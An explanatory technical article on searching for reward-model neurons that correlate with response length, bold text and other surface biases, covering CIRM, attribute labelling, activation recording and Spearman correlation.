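# Finding neurons in a reward model that correlate with response length and other known biases

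## What the search looks for: reward models, neurons and length bias

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score for how good the response is, instead of text. Developers use these scores to train chatbots because asking people to rate every answer would cost far too much. The best documented of the scores' known faults is length bias, where many reward models give higher scores to longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Bold type, lists and exclamation marks can also raise scores without making the answer better.

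Researchers can look for the cause of length bias inside a reward model by measuring the length of many responses, recording every neuron's activity as the model processes them, and picking out the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with length. The main published example is *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), which presents a method called CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models). Computing the correlations is much easier than working out what a strong one means.

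### How a reward model gets its scores

Developers train a reward model on comparisons, in which people or another language model mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train the whole network to score the marked response higher than the other.

The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If the two responses y1 and y2 have scores r1 and r2, then

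p(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher.

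The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A score of −3 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The formula also contains no term for quality. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, training will push the network to score longer answers higher for as long as doing so reduces the loss.

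Developers use a reward model's scores in several ways, and each passes any bias in the scores into the language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers with higher scores. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, without retraining the model. Reward models can also label data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Shinoda and colleagues, for instance, had reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

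### Inside the network

Reward models of this kind are transformers, like current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has two blocks that each add their output to the vector, so the vector at any position is a running sum of the outputs of all the layers so far.

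The attention block moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices, called projections, to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and a second position's key determines how much of the second position's value moves to the first. An output projection then maps the result back into the running sum. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. In models of the Llama and Gemma families, which CIRM uses, a gate projection and an up projection each expand the vector to several times its original size. The block passes the gate projection's result through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two expanded vectors coordinate by coordinate, and uses a down projection to shrink the product back to the original size.

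In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole prompt and response. The new output layer, called the reward head, takes that vector as input. The head is linear, which means it multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.

A neuron is one coordinate of a vector computed inside the network, and its activation is its value at a given token position in a given input. In many interpretability papers, the word refers only to coordinates in the feed-forward block. Shinoda and colleagues also count coordinates of the attention projections, which gives them 1,246,976 neurons in a reward model with two billion parameters.

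### Length bias

Length bias means that a reward model gives a higher score to a longer answer of equal or lower quality. Similarly, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) counts a win for the longer answer as length bias only if its content is the same or worse. The bias can also favor shorter answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines it as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of quality, and lists verbosity, a preference for needless detail or repetition, as a separate fault.

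Shinoda and colleagues open with an example of two responses to a prompt about why leaves change color in autumn. Response A begins with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and includes the false claim that scientists have discovered an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red and purple. Response B explains in two plain sentences that chlorophyll fades as daylight decreases and other pigments become visible. FsfairX, an openly available reward model built on Llama 3, scored A higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for B. With CIRM applied, the order reversed, with A at −3.1250 and B at −3.0625.

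The example is weaker than it looks. A gap of 0.0156 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 50.4%, barely above chance. All four scores are also, to within rounding, multiples of 1/64, the spacing between numbers of this size in the bfloat16 format. If the model ran in that format, the two answers' scores were one rounding step apart. A and B also differ in length, bold type, paragraphs and exclamation marks, so we can't determine from the scores alone which of these mattered.

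Small gaps in score can still cause harm. Best-of-N sampling and DPO labelling use only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap. In RLHF, the optimal policy under the usual objective multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^((r1 − r2)/β). At β = 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues used to train with a different reward model, a gap of 0.0156 would more than double the odds of the false answer.

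Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that the score rose strongly with length. They suspected that human annotators tend to prefer longer answers and that the model had learned this preference. A year later, according to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Prasann Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length and still got most of RLHF's gain over supervised training.

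Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found the same thing more recently in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained a standard reward model on human comparisons of answers to questions, and measured a Spearman correlation of 0.51 between its scores and response length. (Spearman correlation, written rho, compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.) This correlation cannot separate the effect of length from that of content, since longer answers often contain more. Kim and colleagues tried to separate them by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses at a different length with the same meaning. They flagged a pair as biased if the reward model's ranking reversed in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions. With a three-billion-parameter reward model, they flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.43%. They had first kept only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so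 this rate does not apply to preference data in general. Some of the reversals may also come from near ties, which almost any rewording could reverse.

It is less clear how far the newest reward models share this fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length-related bias in all five models they tested, but the newer ones penalised verbose answers. Bu and colleagues report that the problem did not appear in every combination of model and dataset in their preliminary experiments. Anyone planning a neuron search should therefore first measure whether the reward model has a length bias, and in which direction, because a search that keeps the most strongly correlated neurons will return some even if the model has no such bias.

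### When longer is better

Part of the link between length and reward is legitimate. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes that people usually prefer detailed and comprehensive responses, which take more words. The length people want also depends on the question. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", where users tend to want a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they want just the fact.

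In their experiments, two existing debiasing methods that ignore this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to roughly −0.1, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with one method and 57.9% with the other. Their own method, which lets the prompt determine how much length should count, reached a correlation of −0.02 with an accuracy of 63.2%. The accuracy gain over the untreated model is small, but the comparison suggests that a correlation near zero is a poor target by itself, because the three debiased models all came close to it and still differed by more than five points in accuracy.

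The simplest corrections adjust the score without changing the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists dividing the reward by the response length and fitting a regression to remove the effect of length. Division is risky because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. In the leaves example, where both scores are negative, it would widen the false answer's lead. Regression avoids that problem, but it removes whatever correlates with length, including the detail that people wanted. Researchers search for neurons in the hope that the network represents length and useful detail at least partly in different places, so that they could remove the first and keep the second. This hypothesis may be wrong for any particular network.

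### The search in five steps

1. **Label.** Choose a bias attribute, meaning a measurable property of a response, fixed in advance, that should not by itself change the score. Length in characters is the standard case. Measure it on every response in a collection, the selection set.
2. **Record.** Run the reward model on each prompt and response, and store the activation of every neuron. CIRM does this at the last token only.
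3. **Score.** For each neuron, compute the correlation between its activation and the attribute across the selection set. CIRM uses Spearman correlation.
4. **Select.** Keep the neurons with the highest and the lowest correlations. These are the candidate neurons.
5. **Test.** Overwrite the candidates' activations with a fixed value, an operation known as ablation, and see whether the scores change as the bias would predict.

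Shinoda and colleagues used 500 instances from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, to select neurons that correlate with five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap in wording between prompt and response. They then ablated the selected neurons by setting each one to its median activation.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how the neurons will be used. Monitoring needs the least, since a stable correlation is enough for an engineer to track an attribute on new data using the candidate neurons. This has little value for length, which is easy to measure directly, but is more useful for attributes that are hard to measure. Explaining why a reward model overrates long answers also requires evidence that the neurons contribute to the score. Removing the bias requires still more evidence, because the intervention must lower only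 the unearned part of the score without causing problems elsewhere. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to RLHF training, responses became shorter, but the language model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Two claims to keep apart

The first four steps can establish that a neuron's activation varies with length. To explain or remove the bias, we need to know whether length changes the reward through that neuron. In causal inference, such a neuron is called a mediator. For a neuron to be a mediator, a change in length must change its activation, and that change in activation must change the reward.

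A neuron's activation can correlate with response length without affecting the reward. If the reward head gives a coordinate of the final vector a weight of zero, that coordinate could follow length perfectly, with a rho of 1, and still add nothing to the score. It is also normal for a network to represent length. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well language models follow instructions about length, describes a regression that recovers the length of a response from a model's internal vectors at the last token, even in the shallow layers. Those models generate text and have no reward head. Almost any reward model, biased or not, therefore probably has neurons that vary with length.

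Shinoda and colleagues treat the selected neurons as mediators in their causal diagram and call them "bias-specific" as soon as they are selected. "Candidate neurons" is a safer name until an intervention has shown that length affects the score through them.

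## Defining the bias attributes and building the labelled responses

The first step of the search labels each response with a number for an attribute, such as its length or amount of bold text. The formula for this label and the choice of responses both limit what a correlation can mean, because a neuron may correlate with the label by tracking something else that varies with it in the data.

### CIRM's five formulas

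Shinoda and colleagues compute all five attributes directly from the text, with no human or model judging the response. For a prompt q and a response y:

| Attribute | Formula |
|---|---|
| Length | number of characters in y |
| Paragraphs | number of double line breaks in y |
| Overlap | (tokens of y that also occur in q) / (all tokens of y) |
| Exclamation marks | number of "!" in y |
| Bold text | number of double asterisks in y |

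Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chatbots use, puts a double asterisk on each side of a bold phrase, so counting double asterisks counts each phrase twice. This doesn't affect a Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks. Code and mathematics are more of a problem, because a double asterisk means "to the power of" in Python, an exclamation mark can be a factorial or part of "not equal", and blank lines in a program count as paragraph breaks. Stripping code and formulas before counting is safer.

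Other researchers measure length in tokens, including Kim and colleagues and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), whose *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* studies surface features that reward models overrate. Token and character counts are both easy to compute. They should rank responses in English prose almost identically, but they diverge for code, numbers and languages that a tokenizer splits into small pieces. A character count keeps the label the same across reward models with different tokenizers. A token count is closer to what the network receives, and a neuron that tracks the position of the last token would correlate better with token count.

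Raw counts of exclamation marks, bold text and paragraph breaks rise with length even when the style stays the same. A writer who uses one exclamation mark every 200 words will produce about five in a 1,000-word answer and one in a 200-word answer. Dividing by the number of words removes this effect but makes the label erratic for short answers. For example, the reply "Sure!" has one exclamation mark per word.

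Overlap is already a ratio, and it tends to fall with length. If we treat each word as a token, five of the 13 words in the first sentence of the short, correct answer about autumn leaves also occur in the prompt, an overlap of 0.38. The second sentence adds 19 words, none of them in the prompt, and the overlap drops to 0.16. The paper does not specify whether a repeated word counts once or every time. If it counts once, the numerator cannot exceed the number of distinct words in the prompt, so the ratio must shrink as a response grows.

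### The 500 instances from RewardBench

CIRM's selection set is a random sample of 500 instances from the filtered version of RewardBench. An instance is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better, and the benchmark groups its prompts into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. CIRM uses the same 500 instances to compute the correlations and the medians that later replace the activations, and to choose the number of neurons to keep. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such a small set risks overfitting.

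The paper does not state whether the correlation includes both responses from each instance. If it does, there are 1,000 data points, but they come in pairs that share a prompt, so they carry less information than 1,000 independent responses. If it includes only the preferred responses, there are 500 points, and few of them contain the errors that a reward model should penalise. The paper also gives no breakdown of the sample by category.

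The published accuracies can be used to estimate how common each attribute is in the rest of the benchmark, which served as the test set. Shinoda and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response has more of an attribute and pairs in which it has less, and the percentages fit only certain numbers of pairs. When the preferred response has more bold text, for instance, every accuracy is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 pairs. The table below gives the smallest numbers of pairs that reproduce the published accuracies of the unmodified models and CIRM. These numbers are calculated from the accuracies and do not appear in the paper.

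| Attribute | Pairs where the preferred response has more | Pairs where it has less |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 885 | 1,210 |
| Overlap | 346 | 257 |
| Paragraphs | 222 | 279 |
| Exclamation marks | 141 | 97 |
| Bold text | 50 | 3 |

The rows for overlap and paragraphs are puzzling. Overlap is a ratio, so it should differ in nearly every pair whose responses differ in length, but only 603 pairs appear to differ in it. The grouping may follow a rule the paper does not mention. For paragraphs, the accuracies of the two length corrections that the paper compares with CIRM are consistent with 95 and 216 pairs instead, which suggests that the paragraph groups were not the same throughout.

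### Rare attributes

If these numbers are right, at most 2.5% of the test pairs differ in bold text (53 out of at least 2,095). A random sample of 500 would then contain about a dozen such pairs. Some other pairs may have equal amounts of bold text, but most responses in the selection set probably have none, so their labels are tied at zero.

Ties limit how high a correlation can go. Spearman's method gives tied responses the average of their ranks. If a share z of the labels is zero and the rest all differ, then in a large sample the highest rho that a neuron without ties can reach is

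√(1 − z³).

The highest possible rho is 0.94 when half the labels are zero, but only 0.27 when 97.5% are. A rho of 0.25 would therefore be weak for length but close to the maximum for bold text. The bold-text correlation would also depend on a handful of responses, so a neuron that happened to activate on their subject matter could rank first.

The answers that reward models now score look quite different. In experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, the language model Gemma 2's answers to MT-Bench, a chatbot test, contained an average of 14.82 double asterisks, which mark bold text. A selection set of answers from the language models that the reward model will score would make bold text common enough to study.

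### What else changes with length

Even common attributes are hard to separate in natural responses, because longer answers usually have more paragraphs and more formatting. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of GRM, the smaller of the two reward models they edited, and used the adjusted scores to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. With this length penalty, among pairs that differed in paragraph count, the share in which the best answer had more paragraphs fell from 55.88% to 39.06%. The corresponding share for bold text fell from 65.25% to 55.44%. A neuron that responds to paragraph breaks would correlate with length in such data, and we could not tell from the correlation alone whether it responds to paragraph breaks or to length.

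Length also correlates with quality, but the direction depends on the dataset. In the RewardBench estimates above, the preferred response is shorter in 58% of the pairs that differ in length, so a neuron that responds to errors could correlate positively with length. The same neuron could correlate negatively in a dataset where people prefer fuller answers. Bold text is more strongly tied to quality, since the preferred response has more of it in 50 of 53 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 2,500 examples from a widely used training dataset, where annotators chose the response formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other response wasn't.

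Longer responses tend to contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects the judgements of language models through the amount of information in a response. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the reward rises with length when the extra tokens add real content, and that in an uncorrected reward model this relation levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens. A selection set with many very short answers would therefore confound length with information more than a set of long answers would.

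Response length also depends on the kind of prompt. Refusals of dangerous requests are usually short, while solutions to reasoning problems can be many lines long. A neuron that detects refusals would have a strong negative correlation with length across the whole benchmark, even if its activation were uncorrelated with length within each category. Partial correlation can adjust for measured attributes, but quality and information are hard to measure.

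### Pairs of responses to the same prompt

The simplest selection set is a collection of unrelated prompts and responses. It is easy to collect, and the text is varied and natural, but it removes none of these confounders. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes one of them, the effect of the prompt. We correlate the difference in activation between the two responses with the difference in their lengths. If a neuron's activation is the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the response, the prompt's part cancels. RewardBench already comes in pairs, so CIRM's data would allow this comparison without further collection.

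The better response may still be systematically longer or shorter, and may have more paragraphs. To help with quality, a selection set could contain equal numbers of pairs in which the longer response is better and pairs in which the shorter one is, at each size of length difference. *BiasReducer* goes further in one test, using 1,000 natural pairs where people preferred the shorter response although the other was at least 1.3 times longer and had no less formatting.

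However, balancing does not remove everything that accompanies length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) balanced a reward model's training data so that preferred answers were longer about as often as they were shorter, by similar amounts. On one dataset, the reward still correlated strongly with length. The experiment involved training a model rather than looking for neurons, but it suggests that length can still affect the reward through features that balancing does not remove.

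### Controlled pairs

A controlled pair consists of two responses that have the same content but differ in one attribute. For bold text, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks, a short program can make these pairs by deleting the asterisks, replacing each exclamation mark with a full stop, or joining paragraphs. The program can also add bold text to plain responses, which provides enough examples even when bold text is rare in the original data. Length is harder to vary because it requires writing extra words, usually with a language model.

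Kim and colleagues built the largest such set among the studies discussed here. They sorted responses into five bins by token count, from very short to very long, and treated responses in the same bin as equal in length. They then used GPT-4o-mini to produce two kinds of variants. To change length but keep content, it inserted or deleted filler, repeated or pruned sentences, paraphrased, or changed the format. To change content within the same length bin, it removed or added detail, substituted information, or made figurative expressions literal. From 50,000 original pairs, they obtained about 474,000 comparisons that vary length and 471,000 that vary content.

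Both sorts are useful for a neuron search because a neuron that follows length should change when the wording becomes longer and stay roughly the same when only the content changes. The editing operation that changes the format alters paragraph and bold counts along with length, so it is unsuitable for separating those attributes.

The rewriter can also change the information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise in ten words. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, and a fall in cortisol, so it also has new facts and more technical vocabulary. A neuron that responds to this pair may be responding to the length, the new facts, or the vocabulary.

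Automatic checks may miss such changes. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning, and it rejected less than half a percent of the length variants. In *CoLD*, a study of reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked 300 rewrites by hand. They passed 95.3% and failed about 14. The two sets of rewrites are not comparable, but a rejection rate as low as the classifier's is worth checking by hand. Zheng and colleagues also told the rewriter to keep any mistakes in the original, since correcting them would change the quality. They made other longer versions by duplicating each step, which adds repetition but no information. A neuron that responds to both duplicated and reworded text is a better candidate for length than one that responds to only one of them.

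### Rewriting twice

Rewriters have habits of their own. They fix typos, tidy the formatting and smooth the style even when the instruction is to change nothing else. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of having been rewritten. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting every response a second time, back to its original attribute, and comparing only the two rewrites. For a short response y, the estimated effect of length on the reward R is

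R(longer rewrite of y) − R(that rewrite, shortened again).

One of the paper's examples is a forum answer about video game controls, written without capital letters. A reward model scored it at 0.1167, a longer rewrite at 0.1546 and a shortened version of that rewrite at 0.1474. The usual comparison, between the original and the longer rewrite, attributes 0.038 points to length, but comparing the two rewrites attributes only 0.007. Averaging over the eight length examples in the appendix gives 0.019 for the usual comparison and 0.002 for the comparison between rewrites. Eight responses are too few for an estimate, but they show how much the rewriter's tidying can contribute to the score difference.

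Reber and colleagues tested the method on an effect that should be close to zero, that of an initial vowel on a film review's score from FsfairX, the larger of the two models that CIRM edits. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing natural reviews gave a spurious penalty for initial vowels, as did comparing originals with single rewrites, and both penalties grew with the number of typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. With real reward models, natural comparisons gave much larger effects of length than double rewrites did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. In a neuron search, many of the neurons with the highest correlations in natural data could therefore be responding to something other than the attribute being studied.

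The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter that lengthens an answer tends to add explanation, and one that shortens it may cut some, so the information changes along with length and does not cancel. The second assumption is also doubtful in a neuron search, which would use a neuron's activation in place of the reward, because many neurons are nonlinear functions of their inputs.

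The method is cheap enough to try, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o. But padded text is unusual, and a neuron that responds to padding may barely respond to a long answer that someone wrote naturally. A sensible compromise is to look for candidate neurons in natural pairs and keep those that also respond in controlled pairs.

### Checks before recording activations

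1. **Correlations among the labels.** Compute the Spearman correlation between every two attributes, and between each attribute and the preference label. Repeat this within each category of prompt. If length and paragraph count rank the responses almost identically, the search will return much the same neurons for both.
2. **Share of zeros.** Report it for every attribute, together with the ceiling √(1 − z³). If the ceiling is low, add responses that contain the attribute, either natural ones or edited ones.
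3. **A held-out split by prompt.** Set aside some prompts before computing any correlation, and keep all responses to a prompt, including rewrites, on the same side of the split. Otherwise a neuron that responds to the topic of a prompt can appear to pass on new data.

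## Recording activations and scoring every neuron

Running the reward model on the labelled responses produces a table of activations, with one row per response and one column per neuron. Before scoring the columns, we have to decide which vectors in the network to record and at which token positions.

### What counts as a neuron

The broadest definition of "neuron" in common use comes from the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), which applies the word to a single dimension of the output of any network component. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), which looks for neurons tied to particular languages, uses a narrow definition that counts only the outputs of the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) also searches only feed-forward blocks. One argument for the narrow definition is that the nonlinear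 function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives individual coordinates a role of their own in the computation.

Using CIRM's broader definition of a neuron, Shinoda and colleagues count 2,232,320 neurons in FsfairX and 1,246,976 in GRM. We can work out what these totals probably include from each model's vector sizes.

FsfairX has a running-sum vector of 4,096 numbers and feed-forward vectors of 14,336, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. Its attention blocks have 32 heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step and share eight sets of keys and values. GRM's developers fine-tuned it from a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, according to its model card on Hugging Face. That version's configuration file, also on Hugging Face, gives sizes of 2,304 for the running sum and 9,216 for the feed-forward vectors. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024) gives the number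 and size of the attention heads and lists the parts of a Gemma 2 layer. These parts include four normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size, while a Llama layer has two.

Adding up the outputs of every part of a layer gives:

| Output | FsfairX | GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Key and value projections | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Attention output projection | 4,096 | 2,304 |
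| Gate and up projections | 28,672 | 18,432 |
| Nonlinear function | 14,336 | 9,216 |
| Down projection | 4,096 | 2,304 |
| Normalisation steps | 8,192 | 9,216 |
| Output of a whole block | 4,096 | 2,304 |
| **Total per layer** | **69,632** | **47,872** |

FsfairX has 32 layers and GRM has 26, and each model has one more normalisation step after the last layer:

69,632 × 32 + 4,096 = 2,232,320

47,872 × 26 + 2,304 = 1,246,976

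Both results match the published totals exactly. This count is an inference from arithmetic, but a different count would be unlikely to fit both models. Attaching a recording function to every part of the network that outputs a vector would also give the same number. The last row could be either the feed-forward block's output or the whole layer's output, because the two have the same size.

Anyone repeating the calculation should take the feed-forward size from the configuration file. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists it as 18,432 for the same model, apparently because it counts the gate and up projections together.

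### What the count does to "less than 2%"

If this reconstruction is right, feed-forward neurons in the usual sense make up only 20.6% of the neurons in FsfairX (14,336 × 32 = 458,752 feed-forward neurons) and 19.2% of those in GRM.

Some of the others nearly duplicate each other. Each output of the nonlinear function depends on a single coordinate of the gate projection, so the two often rank responses in nearly the same order. If the last row of the table is the feed-forward block, its output is identical to the down projection's, and every neuron appears twice with the same correlation. A list of the 500 highest correlations could then contain far fewer than 500 distinct signals.

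The broad count also affects the claim that CIRM edits less than 2% of a reward model's neurons. For GRM, Shinoda and colleagues divide 21,500 edited neurons by 1,246,976 to get 1.7%. If all the edited neurons were among the 705,536 projection outputs, the share would be 3.0%. For FsfairX, it would rise from 0.085% to 0.14%. But the 21,500 is a sum over five attributes, so a neuron selected for both length and paragraphs counts twice, which makes the true share lower.

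All of these fractions are small, so CIRM leaves most neurons alone whichever count is used. But percentages from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. CIRM borrows its selection rule from *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024), which reports 1,359,872 neurons for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. That number is 42,496 × 32, which matches only a count of the projections' outputs. The share of neurons edited is also a poor guide to how much an edit changes the computation, since some coordinates influence the score much more than others.

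### Which token to record

A neuron has a separate value at every token, so the search has to reduce these to one number per response. Shinoda and colleagues used the value at the last token for simplicity, but this is also the only position that feeds the reward head.

The last token is usually the same in every response, though, because chat formats end each turn with a fixed marker. The first layer therefore receives the same vector at that position each time. Its query, key and value projections act on that vector before attention brings in information from other positions, so their activations at the last token are constant across the selection set. Correlation is undefined for a constant, and software returns "not a number" for it. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, sorts such values to the end of a list. Code that sorts the correlations in ascending order and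 takes the last k as the highest would pick these constant neurons first. It is safer to drop every neuron whose activations don't vary before ranking. Rounding can leave tiny differences between values that should be equal, so the cutoff for variation should be slightly above zero.

The last-token rule also misses neurons that activate only earlier in the response. For example, a neuron might activate at each double asterisk, and attention might later carry the result to the last token. The neuron itself may be inactive there because the last token isn't a double asterisk.

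Kojima and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text except padding, because they wanted neurons that stay active throughout a text in a given language. The method they adapted took the maximum over tokens instead. For a reward model, the average should cover only the response, because otherwise a long prompt will dominate the average when the response is short.

An average measures density, which may not match the label. If the neuron above has an activation of 1 at each double asterisk and 0 elsewhere, a response with 10 of them in 500 tokens averages 0.02, while one with 5 in 100 tokens averages 0.05. The first response has the higher CIRM label but the lower average. A sum would match the label for bold text, but it is useless for length. A neuron that stays near 0.3 at every token, whatever the text, has a sum of about 0.3 times the number of tokens,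 so it would correlate almost perfectly with length. The maximum has a milder version of this problem, because a neuron has more chances to reach a high value in a longer response.

### Neurons that count tokens

The remaining option is to record the activations at every token and look for neurons whose activation tracks the number of tokens so far. Researchers found length-tracking neurons this way in LSTMs well before anyone looked for them in reward models. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time and passes a memory vector, the cell state, from each step to the next. In 2016, Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret found neurons in translation networks that count tokens and regulate the length of the translation, according to Liu, Levy and colleagues in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018).

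Liu and colleagues trained LSTMs to recall the middle token of a sequence, a task that a network can solve by counting. Using a network with 100 hidden units and sequences of 300 tokens, they fitted linear regressions to predict the number of tokens processed so far. The full cell state gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.998, the best single neuron 0.919, and the next best 0.901. The activations of both neurons rose steadily up to the middle token and then fell to nearly zero.

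A neuron-by-neuron search would have found these two easily, but it would have understated how precisely the whole network encoded the count. A search at the last token would have missed both, because their activations were close to zero by then. Transformers have no cell state and these networks were tiny, so neither point is certain to carry over to a reward model.

Recording a large model's activations at every token takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, FsfairX's 2,232,320 activations take about 4.5 megabytes per token. A thousand responses averaging 500 tokens each need 4.5 gigabytes if we record only the last token of each response, and 2.2 terabytes if we record every token. We can use less storage by scoring all neurons at the last token and then recording every token only for the highest-scoring ones.

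The position of the last token equals the combined length of the prompt, the response and any formatting markers. A neuron that tracks position will therefore correlate with response length, but less strongly when prompt lengths vary a lot. Computing the neuron's correlation with prompt length as well will usually show that it tracks position.

### Spearman correlation

To compute a Spearman correlation, we replace both the activations and the attribute values with their ranks. If there are n responses without ties, and d is the difference between a response's two ranks, then

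rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Take six responses:

| Length in characters | 120 | 340 | 560 | 900 | 1,500 | 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Rank of length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank of activation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| d² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. The neuron ranks the responses correctly except for two swapped neighbouring pairs.

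The main alternative is Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. In the example, r is 0.96. If the longest response had 21,000 characters instead of 2,100, Pearson correlation would fall to 0.85, although nothing about the neuron has changed. Spearman correlation would stay at 0.886, because the longest response would still rank sixth.

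Response lengths are usually skewed this way, with many moderate answers and a few very long ones, so a score based on ranks is a sensible default. We also don't have to decide whether activation should rise linearly with length, its logarithm or its square root, since all three give the same ranks. Pearson correlation with the logarithm of length is a reasonable second score. It tests for a linear relationship, and a neuron that does well on both scores is less likely to have done so only because of a few extreme responses.

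Rho is computed from ranks, so it doesn't reflect how much a neuron's activation changes. A neuron whose activation rises from 0.001 to 0.002 as responses get longer can have the same rho as one whose activation rises from 1 to 20, even though the two could have very different effects on the reward.

Spearman correlation can also miss a relationship that changes direction. Suppose the activations for the six responses were 0.1, 0.6, 1.2, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2. This neuron activates most on responses of medium length, but its rho is only 0.03. CIRM would leave it out, even though it would matter if a reward model favored responses of a certain length.

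The short formula above does not allow for ties. Statistical software handles them by computing Pearson correlation on the ranks, with tied responses sharing their average rank. Activations can be tied as well as labels, because activations are rounded. FsfairX's configuration file specifies the bfloat16 number format, which has only 128 distinct values between 1 and 2, so if a neuron's activations for a thousand responses all fall in that range, many will be tied. The effect on rho is small unless the activations cluster in a narrow band. Recording them in a more precise format helps only if the model also runs in one.

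### Scores for yes/no labels

Some attributes are easier to treat as present or absent. For example, when most responses have no bold text, recording whether a response contains any may be more informative than recording how much it contains.

Kojima and colleagues used labels of this kind to find neurons that respond to one language and not to others. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and labelled a text 1 if it was in the target language and 0 otherwise. They then scored each neuron as a detector of the target language, using average precision. To compute this, we sort the texts from highest to lowest activation. At each text with label 1, we compute the share of 1s among the texts up to and including that one, and then average these shares. The score is 1 if every text labelled 1 comes before every text labelled 0. If four texts have the labels 1, 0, 1, 0 in order of activation,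 the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

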